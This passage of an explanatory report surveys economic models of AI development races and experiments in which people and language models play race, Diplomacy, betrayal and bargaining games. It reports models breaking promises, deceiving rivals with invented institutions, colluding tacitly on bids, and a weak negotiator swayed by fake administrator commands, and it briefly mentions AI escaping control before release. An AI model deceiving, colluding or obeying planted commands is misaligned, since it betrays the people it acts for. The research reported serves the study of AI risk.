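Under the *racing* strategy, a firm always goes at full speed. Under the *pacing* strategy, firms that are tied race up to the safety threshold and then move along it at speed *g*. If they are slightly above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up. A firm that is behind races until it draws level, and the leader may pause or slow down to let it.

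To compare the two, suppose both firms start exactly at the threshold and the hazard above it is constant. If both pace, there is no risk and profits grow at *g*(α − β), so each firm is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) times its current annual profit. If both race, profits grow faster but may end at any time, and each firm is worth 1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ) times its current profit. Joint pacing pays at least as much as joint racing when

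λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the growth that the firms give up by pacing. If *g* is 0.5 and α − β is 0.04, this is 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02, or 2% a year. The firms therefore do better by pacing if racing carries a hazard of more than 2% a year. A 2% annual hazard means about an 18% chance of disaster within ten years. With a discount rate of 12%, a pacing firm is worth 10 times its current profit. A racing firm is worth 11.1 times its current profit if the hazard is 1%, but only 9.1 times if it is 3%.

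### When each strategy is an equilibrium

That calculation only compares two outcomes. Fudenberg and Koh work out separate cutoffs for whether a firm would stick to pacing when it could race instead, and whether it would keep racing against a rival that races. With a constant hazard, pacing is an equilibrium if λ is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β), the same cutoff as before. Racing is an equilibrium if λ is at most (1 − *g*)α. This upper cutoff depends on α itself, so it can't be calculated just from knowing that α − β is 0.04. If α is 0.10 and β is 0.06, the upper cutoff is 0.05.

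| Hazard in this example | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2% a year | Yes | No |
| 2% to 5% a year | Yes | Yes |
| Above 5% a year | No | Yes |

Below 2%, a firm can get at least the racing payoff by racing, whatever its rival does, so no promise to pace forever will hold.

Between 2% and 5%, both firms would rather pace together, but neither can make this happen alone. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gains a short period of safety but loses its lead. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that does this gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing at once. Pacing can last if each firm expects the other to pace until someone races, and then to race permanently. That threat is believable because racing is also an equilibrium.

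When the risk of disaster is above 5% a year, a leader would slow down for a while even against a rival that never slows down. The leader loses growth at a rate of (1 − *g*)α, or 5% a year, but avoids a larger risk. A firm that is level with its rival cannot avoid the risk this way, because the rival would advance into danger anyway.

Even firms that follow the pacing strategy will race if safety has fallen too far behind. At a hazard of 3%, they will pause if they are above the threshold by up to about one year of full-speed development, which safety research takes two years to make up. Beyond that, they would rather take the risk than wait. At a hazard of 6%, the limit rises to nearly three years of development. If an industry delays pacing, its firms may therefore no longer find it worthwhile.

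Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the cutoffs in the example fall from 2% and 5% to 1% and 2.5%, because pacing slows growth less. When the hazard increases with distance above the threshold, the cutoffs apply to an *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold just as valuable. More patient firms are then more willing to pace, since they care more about the higher hazard later in the race.

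### Hidden capabilities

Fudenberg and Koh account for unreleased models by adding a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it. Rivals first see a model when it is deployed, so a firm that secretly abandons pacing can race for the whole lag before its rival notices. It keeps the resulting lead even if the rival then races too.

In the running example, with a hazard of 3%, firms can sustain pacing if the lag is no more than 3.9 years. At 2.1%, where pacing is only slightly better than racing, they can sustain it only if the lag is no more than about four months. Above the upper cutoff of 5%, they can sustain pacing however long the lag is, and below 2% they cannot sustain it at all.

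Firms could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator follow their internal research. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that METR, a group that tests AI systems, might do this. In this part of the model, a hidden AI system earns nothing and endangers nobody until its developer deploys it. Real AI systems can escape control or speed up research before release, so these figures probably understate the harm from hidden progress.

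*Racing to Ruin* adds the problem of trust. In its model, a firm that stops can never restart, and each firm suspects its rival may be a type that never stops. If trust is low, both race until disaster strikes. If trust is somewhat higher, they may stop at once or race to disaster, depending on what they expect of each other. Somewhat faster detection can make this worse, because a firm that will soon know whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait for proof. If detection becomes faster still, stopping first is safe again, because the rival will quickly follow.

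The two models reach opposite findings on information because they make different assumptions about what developers can do with it. Developers in Armstrong and colleagues' model can only adjust how much they cut corners on safety, while those in Fudenberg and Koh's can also respond to a rival's restraint by holding back themselves. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) summarises related work in which publishing capabilities lowers the risk of disaster, except when rivalry is intense and cutting corners on safety almost guarantees winning the race.

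### Why a bigger disaster might not deter anyone

David Tan reaches a much gloomier conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). In his model, two players are close to being able to deploy an AI that would dominate the world. Whoever deploys first pays a cost, and may gain that dominance or cause a disaster that hurts both players equally. Waiting does not protect a player from this risk, because its rival will deploy instead.

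Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, and deployment carries a 20% chance of a disaster in which each player loses 500. The first to deploy expects 80 − 100 − 10, or −30. The other expects −100. Each therefore tries to be first, although both would be better off if nobody deployed. If each player would lose 5,000 instead, the payoffs would be −930 and −1,000. Being first would still be better by 70, because the expected loss from disaster is the same for both players and cancels out when their payoffs are compared.

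Tan's result depends on assuming that a player who waits only hands the decision to its rival. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm that slows down may cause its rival to slow down too, so greater danger is a reason to try slowing down. Tan's assumption seems more reasonable in the last weeks of a race between enemies who cannot observe each other, while Fudenberg and Koh's seems more reasonable in a long race between companies that release models every few months.

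Sharing the prize can stop the rush in Tan's model. If the loser received half of it, deploying first would be worth 40 − 100 − 10 = −70 and waiting would be worth −60, so neither player would want to go first. Tan derives the smallest share for the loser that makes the players as cautious as a planner who cares about both of them. With these numbers it is 100/210, or 48%, so a token share would not be enough when the possible disaster is this large. Tan suggests a windfall clause for sharing the prize, but someone would still have to make a dominant winner pay.

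### What a month of delay must buy

In Tan's model, players either deploy or wait. The economist Li Gan instead asks how much risk reduction a developer would demand in return for one more month of delay. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), three labs move from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research. A disaster at any lab wipes out all three. If no disaster occurs, each lab keeps a secure stake and one wins an additional prize, which is half of the industry's total value. The earlier a lab finishes, the better its odds of winning the prize.

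The scenario takes its main figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the transition takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Gan calculates that a racing lab would accept another month of delay only if this lowered the cumulative hazard by 8.3 percentage points. This hurdle has three parts:

| Reason to refuse a month's delay | Percentage points |
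|---|---|
| Discounting, because profits come later | 0.25 |
| Shared hazard, because each lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds | 0.50 |
| The contest, because delay lowers a lab's chance of winning the prize | 7.5 |

A rule that bound all the labs equally would leave only the 0.25 for discounting. Each lab would count the full reduction in danger, and none would gain or lose ground on the others.

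Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their computing on capability research, then sets the contest's strength at 7.5 to explain that share. The figure is therefore not a measurement, but it does show that discounting and shared hazard would be far too weak to explain such a fast race in this scenario.

| | Computing spent on capability research | Length of transition | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
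| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Same labs, but speed does not affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Racing is riskier than following a common rule for two reasons: the labs are competing to win, and each lab doesn't count all the danger it adds. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk. If each lab first has to count all the danger it adds, removing the contest afterwards closes only 39% of the gap. The contest has no single true share because each cause amplifies the other. Its average share over the two orders is 65%, or 44% in a milder version of the scenario, where the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%.

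Sharing the rewards lowers the risk of disaster substantially, even without a rule on speed. When Gan cuts the contested part of the industry's value from half to a quarter and changes nothing else, labs use 8.4% of their computing for capability research and the risk falls from 75% to 49%. Increasing the contested part to three-quarters raises the risk to 81%.

Labs could also end the race by publishing every capability finding immediately, so that nobody could get ahead. Each lab's work would then advance all of them together, so each would take the full danger into account. In practice, labs publish late and keep some work private. Publishing everything would also give the findings to foreign rivals.

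If all three labs raised safety research from 5% to 25% of their computing, the risk would fall to 54%. The increase would help less than one might expect because the labs would also race faster once racing became less dangerous.

### The number of developers and their resources

More competitors generally make a race more dangerous. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed, because each firm has more rivals to beat.

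Gan gets a similar result when each new lab brings its own computing power. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. These figures assume that the total danger at any given speed is the same however many labs there are. If each new lab also adds its own danger, each lab may race less hard as others join, but the overall risk still rises in the cases Gan tried.

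Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that, above a critical number of firms, reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for the firms, but they race anyway. Dziuda explains, in an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe even if it dropped out, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

The number of firms also determines whether more resources make them safer. Giving every firm more computing power always brings the technology sooner. It lowers the chance of disaster when there are few firms, because they can do more safety work, but raises it when there are many. A government that restricts chips might therefore make a concentrated industry less safe, though it would still delay the technology. The Harris account quotes Dziuda in favour of limiting the number of competitors while supporting those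 that remain.

This is an argument for mergers, at least on safety grounds. It says nothing about prices, or about who would control a merged developer.

### Is one comfortable leader safer than several equals?

Taken further, the same reasoning implies that a race is safer when one developer is so far ahead that it can be careful and still win. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the winner's safety rises directly with its lead. Jensen and colleagues make a similar argument using a model in which developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. If one developer gets a large enough subsidy, the others can hardly compete. It can then focus on safety, and the chance of disaster falls towards zero.

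However, a small subsidy can do harm. The favoured developer is still in a close race, so it spends part of the money on performance, and more powerful systems may be harder to make safe. Helping a more careful developer can also backfire, unless that developer thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rivals think it is. Because the leading developers are so close, anyone trying to give one of them a comfortable lead would first have to pass through the stage where a subsidy can do harm.

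A large lead can also make a developer less willing to slow down. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, profits depend on the gap between the firms, so a leader that slows down loses profit as its rival catches up. With the example's numbers and a hazard of 3%, a leader at the safety threshold will let its rival catch up only if its lead is worth less than about 1.9 years of full-speed development. With a bigger lead, it has too much to lose and keeps racing. It will slow down regardless of the size of its lead only if the hazard is above 5%.

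These models differ on whether the race has a finish line. In Armstrong's and Jensen's models, a developer that is sure to win gains nothing more from speed, while in Fudenberg and Koh's, a leader always earns more by being further ahead. AI companies currently sell better systems every few months, which looks more like Fudenberg and Koh's model. A race to a decisive lead would have a finish line, but everyone else's safety would then depend entirely on the winner's caution.

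The rivals would react as someone built up such a lead. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who fell behind chose unsafe development more often. Tan expects similar behavior when inspections reveal that a rival is about to finish, since the developer that is behind may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing everything. Powell's account of preventive war also suggests that rivals would act rather than wait as the lead grew.

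A developer also has more reason to race if it thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. Suppose that in Tan's example a developer believes its own AI has a 15% chance of causing disaster and its rival's has a 25% chance. If the loss from a disaster is 500, preventing the rival from deploying first is worth an extra 50. If the loss is 5,000, it is worth an extra 500. Tan calls this extra value the "saviour premium". The developers most afraid of disaster may therefore race hardest, each convinced that it is the safest, though at most one of them can be right.

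Two firms that can watch each other closely may get most of the benefit of having a single leader. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh show that when each firm sees immediately that the other has stopped, competing firms take the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, but no further than an upper limit. In several versions of the model, that limit is close to the monopolist's stopping point. Even the monopolist stops later than the public might like, because it counts only its own losses. If these results carry over to AI, better monitoring would be a more attractive way to reduce risk than giving one developer sole control, because the others would still have a share.

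### What changes with five developers

Some results for two developers also hold for five. The upper limit in *Racing to Ruin* still applies, because each firm that stops knows the others will see it and stop in turn. Tan argues that the harm from a shared disaster still cancels out between any two players. If five equal firms all paced or all raced together, the comparison behind the 2% threshold would not change, as long as each firm's total losses to its rivals stayed the same.

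Keeping five developers to a pacing agreement is much harder. The danger depends on the most capable AI, so if four pace and the fifth races, the four give up profits and are soon no safer than if all five had raced. The four can threaten to resume racing, but doing so would hurt them as well as the cheat. They may also disagree about whether the fifth has cheated, or each may hope that the others will respond instead.

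In a race of five, each developer also has to trust four rivals instead of one. A developer that is 90% sure any given rival would stop when it should can be only 66% sure that all four would, assuming their reliability is independent. Different views of the danger add to the problem, since the least worried developer may set the pace for everyone.

In a larger group, one developer's restraint can make its rivals speed up. In Gan's model, when the race is nearly equal and one lab slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times a lab's secure stake, where *N* is the number of labs. Otherwise they speed up. Any prize is large enough with two labs, but it must be more than 3 times the stake with three labs and more than 15 times with five. A larger slowdown by one lab can still help, but not by much. If one of three labs adopted the common rule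 by itself, its rivals would cut their research from 50% to 35% of their computing, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, compared with 6% if all three adopted it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that rivals will follow a firm that credibly commits to go slower.

Some real competitors also have more connections than others. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulated large populations of developers that compete with their neighbours in a network. Unsafe development was less common when a few developers had many more connections than the rest, which suggests that regulators might influence a whole industry through a handful of companies. But in that model a disaster harms only the developers who took the risk, while an AI that escaped control could also harm careful developers.

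Two-firm models also cannot represent a pact that excludes some developers. Two leading developers could agree to slow down while three followers raced to catch up, but they would be giving up their lead to three rivals at once, any of which might refuse to slow down once it caught up. The leaders might prefer to admit the followers early, while they still had something to offer them, or to cut off their access to chips. Their choice would depend as much on the coalition problems described earlier as on the risk of disaster.

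## How people and AI systems behave in race and bargaining experiments

In theoretical models of a race, each developer works out its best strategy and follows it. People often do not, and the AI agents that might one day negotiate for them may not either. Researchers have started to test both in small race and bargaining games, with stakes of a few pounds or nothing.

### A race between pairs of people

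In July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Each participant ran an imaginary technology company against one rival. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. They also earned points each round, shown here with the first player's points first:

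| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses Safe** | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| **Player chooses Unsafe** | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth and each later round, it had a 20% chance of ending, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2. A tie, the game's version of a shared victory, gave each player 50 points.

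The winner, or each player after a tie, could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The maximum risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Only a player who had chosen Unsafe in every round faced the full risk, while one who had chosen it in half the rounds faced half that risk. The loser faced no risk and kept the points earned in the rounds.

Over nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. If both always choose Unsafe, they can expect 61 each when the maximum risk is 10%, but only 27 when it is 60% and 7 when it is 90%. In the two riskier versions, sharing the prize safely is much better for both, but either player can gain by choosing Unsafe once. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, that player finishes half a step ahead, wins the whole prize, and can expect 99 points even when the maximum risk is 90%.

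Of the 471 people who signed up, 340 finished. After the first round, they chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that a person's taste for gambling would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction.

The researchers looked for other patterns only after their predictions had failed, so these findings need testing on new players. The clearest pattern was imitation. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe more than doubled if the rival had just done so. The effect of falling behind was less consistent than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third, but this result was statistically significant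 in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. After a player's own Unsafe choice, being further behind slightly lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe again.

Because players imitate each other, one player's restraint can encourage the other's. Pacing agreements between AI developers would rely on a similar effect. But a setback in this game hurt only the player who suffered it, so the experiment cannot show how people behave when one developer's recklessness could ruin everyone. The players also had no way to talk or make an agreement.

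### The same race with language models

The following month, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026). Over the first five rounds, the rate of Unsafe choices was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. Three of Google's smaller Gemini models chose Unsafe 73% to 83% of the time, and people averaged 56%.

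The models also differed in how they responded to risk:

| Share of Unsafe choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (after the first round) | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

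Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. This fits the point totals above, where two players who both choose Unsafe do slightly better than two who both choose Safe when the risk is 10%, and far worse when it is 90%. At high risk, Opus 5 never took the single unsafe step that would have beaten a trusting rival. People responded much less to risk and more to each other. Claude Sonnet 5 came closest to people in responding to its rival, whose last move was by far the best predictor of its own. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite showed a weaker version of the same pattern.

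People also varied far more than any model did. Pham and colleagues grouped similar races together and found 11 patterns of play. All 11 occurred among the human players, while Claude Opus 5's races all fell into two. The average behaviour of a group of people is therefore a poor guide to what one person will do, but some models can be predicted well from their average behaviour, which may be useful to a rival that can test the same model.

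Sharing is easier when a model plays against a copy of itself, because two copies that make the same choices always tie and split the prize, whether they play safely or not. Competing companies would probably use different models, and the two-player results don't show how Claude would play against Gemini.

Pham and colleagues ran races with three, four and five players, but only with the two smallest OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. For GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were 84%, 87% and 84%. Adding rivals had no steady effect on either model, and the payoffs also changed with the number of players. When everyone chose Safe in a round, each player gained a third of a point in three-player races but lost a fifth of a point in five-player races. Without instructions about its character, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time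 when leading and 33% when last, somewhat as people do when they fall behind. GPT-5.4-nano played almost the same way in every position.

### Language models at the Diplomacy table

The race game has no negotiation, so a board game such as Diplomacy is a better test of whether AI systems can strike deals. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes two specialised systems that Meta introduced in 2022. Diplodocus played the version without talking, and Cicero negotiated with people in ordinary language. Cicero reached human level, but later research attributed its success mainly to strategy rather than diplomacy.

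General-purpose models could play the full game of Diplomacy by 2025. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) gave them a written description of the board and a list of legal moves. The model under test always played France, against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small model. Each tested model played 20 games, which stopped by the game year 1925. Players had three rounds of messages before each set of moves.

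With negotiation, OpenAI's o3 came first, 0.65 points ahead of Moonshot's Kimi-K2, on a scale where the top score was about 41. Without negotiation, o3's lead was 3.1 points. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relations with other players held it back by making it reluctant to take territory from its allies. Negotiation would then have restrained a strong player, which fits the human records, where games with negotiation have fewer sole winners. But with only 20 games per model, the change in the gap could easily be due to chance.

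These games could not show whether models would agree to share a victory, because the score gave no credit for a draw. It counted years survived and supply centres held, plus a bonus for winning early. Under a similar scoring rule, human players lose some of their interest in stopping a leader.

Duffy and colleagues also counted broken promises in eight games for each of four models. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% and Kimi-K2 51%. Each model broke 10 to 30% of its promises to stay neutral, but 60 to 78% of its promises to join an attack or support another player's units. Some broken promises were probably mistakes rather than betrayals, because the count included failures to act and the game rejected 6 to 14% of the models' orders as invalid. Another language model judged what counted as a promise.

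Tricks that would not work on most people can also work on a weak AI negotiator. In one test, a model playing Turkey had to win over six hostile powers, all run by the small model Mistral-Small. Appeals to reason, fairness and empathy achieved little. Lies and apologies worked better, and fake commands from an administrator worked best, improving relations in 31% of attempts. A developer that sent a cheap model to negotiate might therefore give up part of its share because of a fake command.

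### Betrayal and public promises

In January 2026, a post on the forum LessWrong described 162 games of *So Long Sucker*, the betrayal game by Hausner and colleagues, that four AI models had played against each other. With three chips per player, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B won 67% of games and Google's Gemini 3 Flash won 9%. With seven chips, which made games about three times as long, Gemini won 90% and GPT-OSS won 10%. A commenter pointed out that such win rates depend heavily on the other players' skill.

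The project's website, So Long Sucker, gives somewhat different figures for this stage: 146 games, with Gemini winning 70% of the complex ones. It also reports that 605 people later played against AI opponents and won 88.4% of the time. Gemini had tricked other models partly by inventing fake institutions, including an "alliance bank". Deception that works on AI systems may be much less effective against people, at least with models of this size.

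Models also break promises in much simpler games. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), nine models had to choose an action after learning what they and the other players had publicly announced. On average, they broke their word in 56.6% of cases, and the rate was almost the same with three, four or five players. GPT-5 did so in 63.9% of cases and the small Qwen3-30B in 29.4%. However, the prompt told each model what it had announced and instructed it to maximise its outcome. A person given the same instructions might treat the announcement as part of the game rather than as a promise.

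### Forming groups and sharing resources

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, had six AI agents sort themselves into teams. A team was worth more if its members had different skills, but larger teams lost more value to coordination, and members split the value equally. An arrangement was stable if no agent would rather have been in another team or alone. The agents reached a stable arrangement 41.8% of the time with ordinary instructions, 58.4% when asked to reason step by step, and 73.2% with a prompt written specially for choosing teams.

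Consistency mattered more than perfect judgement. If an arrangement depends on six close decisions, and agents give the same answer 90% of the time on each, the chance that all six decisions stay the same is only about 53%. The models tested were old, from the GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 families. The test also left out the most dangerous kind of defection in a race, in which several members leave together to shut out the rest.

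Agents can cooperate without exchanging messages. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had two Gemini agents bid for shares of a resource worth 2. Each agent paid its bid and got a share in proportion to it. If each considers only its own profit, both bid 0.5 and each makes a profit of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half the resource but makes a profit of 0.9. Over repeated rounds, the agents learned to lower their bids together.

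But Yao and colleagues had explained this opportunity in the prompt and advised the agents to bid low as a signal and punish a rival that took advantage. Agents told to care only about the current round did not cooperate. With more agents, cooperation also failed if each could see only the total of the bids. Cooperation weakened as the last round approached, much as a truce between AI developers might if each expected the race to end soon. The extra profit came from the resource's seller, so a competition authority would call this collusion.

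More capable models can do worse together. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had three or four agents repeatedly decide whether to use a resource that could serve only one or two of them at once. Groups of larger models overloaded it 72.5% of the time, compared with 53.8% for smaller models. Mori and Johnson argue that agents that reason alike tend to make the same choice at once. Three agents sharing a resource that could serve only one would have overloaded it just 26% of the time if each had independently used it with a one-in-three chance.

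That comparison is a little unfair to the models, because an agent that stayed away earned a point only if the others overloaded the resource. Three selfish players who randomised perfectly would each use the resource half the time, and would overload it 50% of the time. The smaller models were close to that rate. The larger ones did worse, although their tests also differed in other ways. If several AI developers relied on similar models for advice, they might all decide to speed up, or to buy the same chips, at the same time.

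### What a change of prompt can do

A few words of instruction can change a model's behaviour more than the rules of the game do. Pham and colleagues told the models that a company's boss was anywhere from very cautious to very fond of risk. Changing the boss from very cautious to very fond of risk raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among people, the share of Unsafe choices in the race differed by only about five points between those most and least willing to gamble in a separate task.

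In *M-CARE* (2026), two copies of Claude Sonnet with no special instructions cooperated in every round of ten games. When Sonnet played against a smaller Claude model with an aggressive prompt, both models cooperated in 46 rounds and both defected in 56. Sonnet never defected first, but it retaliated. In Duffy and colleagues' Diplomacy games, a prompt that urged Devstral-Small to attack raised its wins from three in ten to nine in ten.

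Even meaningless changes to a game's wording can affect how a model plays. Pham and colleagues replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. Its choices varied with the story around the game when P meant Safe, but not when Q did. The model recalled the rules 97% of the time but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time, so its moves were hardly a strategy. Pham and colleagues did not give the stronger models this full test of understanding.

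A company would write its own instructions for an AI negotiator and test them beforehand, so the percentages in these experiments are poor forecasts of how such a negotiator would behave. They are better evidence that the company could easily make it conciliatory or ruthless. A rival that had seen only its conciliatory behaviour would therefore have little reason to trust it.

### Programs that read each other

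AI agents could do something about this lack of trust that people cannot, which is to show each other their code. In the first example from game theory above, two developers each got 45 if both held back and 30 if both raced, while one that raced alone got 70 and left its rival with 10. Suppose each developer hands the decision to a program that can read the other's program before choosing. Both submit this one:

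*If the other program is identical to this one, hold back. Otherwise, race.*

The two programs match, so both hold back and each developer gets 45. If one developer submits a program that races instead, the other program detects the difference and races too, and the developer who switched gets only 30. Neither developer can gain by switching, even if they play only once and no court enforces an agreement. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz named this a *program equilibrium* in 2004.

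A program that holds back only if its rival's code is identical to its own is fragile, because one extra space in the rival's code would set off a race. In 2014, Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano and colleagues studied a program that holds back if it can prove that its rival will hold back against it. Two such programs cooperate even if their code differs. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, guarantees that they can find the proof, so they don't wait for each other forever.

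Caspar Oesterheld proposed a simpler method in 2019. His program holds back immediately with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates its rival's response to it and copies that response. Two of these programs always hold back when they play each other, because the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that holds back without running another simulation. Against Oesterheld's program, a program that always races gets 70 in 5% of cases and 30 in the rest. That averages 32, less than the 45 it could have had by holding back.

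In effect, each program makes a *conditional commitment* to hold back if the other does. People can promise the same thing, but their rivals have to trust them. Such commitments would be much harder to make with real AI systems than with short programs, because a language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, and nobody can yet tell from them whether it would hold back. A developer would also have to prove that the model it showed was the one it was using, and might give away trade secrets by showing it. A trusted inspector could perhaps examine both models without passing on their contents.

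With three developers, each program could hold back only if the other two did. If one refused, all three would then race. A program that still held back after one refusal would avoid this, but each developer would then want to be the one that refused.

### A joint successor

Rival AI systems could also agree to build a new system that pursues a mixture of their aims, and hand control to it. This could solve the commitment problem, because there would no longer be a stronger party tempted to take back what it had promised. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks a joint system would be better for the world than separate systems designed to get along, but that developers may have some reasons to prefer keeping their own.

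They would have to describe the mixture carefully. Suppose A and B build a successor that maximises a weighted total of their aims, with a weight of 55% on A's and 45% on B's. If the value of a share to each of them is its square root, as in the earlier example of diminishing returns, the successor gives A about 60% of the resources and B 40%. If both instead value shares in proportion to their size, every unit adds more to the weighted total when it goes to A, so A gets everything despite the nearly equal weights. B should therefore insist on a guaranteed share of the resources rather than a weight.

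Both sides would also need to check that the successor had the agreed aims and that nobody had kept a private copy of an older system to start again with. The old systems' owners could still try to seize the new one. A joint successor therefore makes most sense once AI systems hold much of the power, or if the owners put the successor's computers under shared control.

### Commitments that clash

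Programs that can read each other's code can sustain cooperation on many different terms. In the example above, each developer can secure 30 by racing, so any outcome that gives each at least 30 can be a program equilibrium. Each developer would like to commit first to the terms that favour it.

Suppose A and B can share 100 equally, or either can commit irrevocably to accept no less than 60:

| | B stays flexible | B demands 60 |
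|---|---|---|
| **A stays flexible** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| **A demands 60** | 60, 40 | 30, 30 |

If A sees that B has already committed, A does better by giving way, which yields 40 rather than 30. Each therefore wants to commit before the other. If neither can see what the other has done, in one equilibrium each commits half the time, so they clash in a quarter of cases.

In a 2019 research agenda on cooperation and conflict between advanced AI systems, Jesse Clifton warned that they could fail to reach a bargain in this way, with catastrophic results. The same year, Daniel Kokotajlo called the rush to commit first a *commitment race*. An agent that stops to learn about its rival may discover that the rival has already committed, so it has an incentive to commit before it knows much. It would then be stuck with that decision even after learning more. Being able to read each other's code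 could make this worse, because a commitment works only if the other side can see it.

The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that making each AI system faithful to its owner would not prevent such a clash. The American and Soviet governments both regarded nuclear war as a disaster in 1962 and still came close to it over Cuba. Two systems may also start from different assumptions about each other, so that one makes a serious threat and the other takes it for a bluff. The danger is greatest when developers are nearly level in the race, because each may fix its system's bargaining habits before seeing what its rival has done, whereas a developer that is clearly behind can adapt to the leader.

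Models from different companies already seem to behave differently. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a set of experiments in which GPT-4 never cooperated again after a single defection. But other OpenAI models forgave too readily, while Google's Gemini models tried to betray their partners more often and lost their trust, according to 404 Media's *Gemini Is Strict and Punitive While ChatGPT Is Catastrophically Cooperative, Researchers Say*. In the simulated nuclear crises described in King's College London's *Shall we play a game*, a Gemini model deliberately made itself seem unpredictable, which might make it hard for an opponent to tell which of its threats were real.

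An agent can resist unfair demands without always refusing them. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested refusing them just often enough that the other side doesn't gain by making them. Suppose B thinks an equal split is fair and A demands 60. If B accepts 65% of the time, A can expect 49.5, slightly less than the 50 it could have had by asking for an equal split. If A sincerely believes that 60 is fair, the two still clash 35% of the time, but they would clash every time if B always refused.

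Developers probably could not write such a rule directly into a language model, because the way it bargains emerges from training. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that they could instead agree on parts of the training, such as what to reward and which opponents the model trains against. They could also all use a bargaining component from the same outside supplier. Competitors might adopt it without negotiating, because it worked well.

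## What the leading AI companies have agreed so far

AI developers still bargain with each other themselves rather than having AI systems do it for them. In the second half of 2026, their employees and chief executives discussed slowing AI development in an open letter, in essays and on social media. By early December, the heads of four leading developers had backed the idea, and two of those companies had delayed some of their training. But no known agreement required any of them to slow down.

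### From an open letter to a White House accord

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and a newer copy lists 1,386 signatories. They said that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody has the tools to deliberately slow frontier AI development as a whole. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and senior people at Google DeepMind and Meta.

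The letter committed no company to anything. It called only for the means to slow down, so people could sign it without wanting a slowdown yet. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, thought it would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. That could matter if, as in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, each company will pace only if it expects the others to.

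Amodei asked for more in his essay of 12 September. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer takes in *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee.
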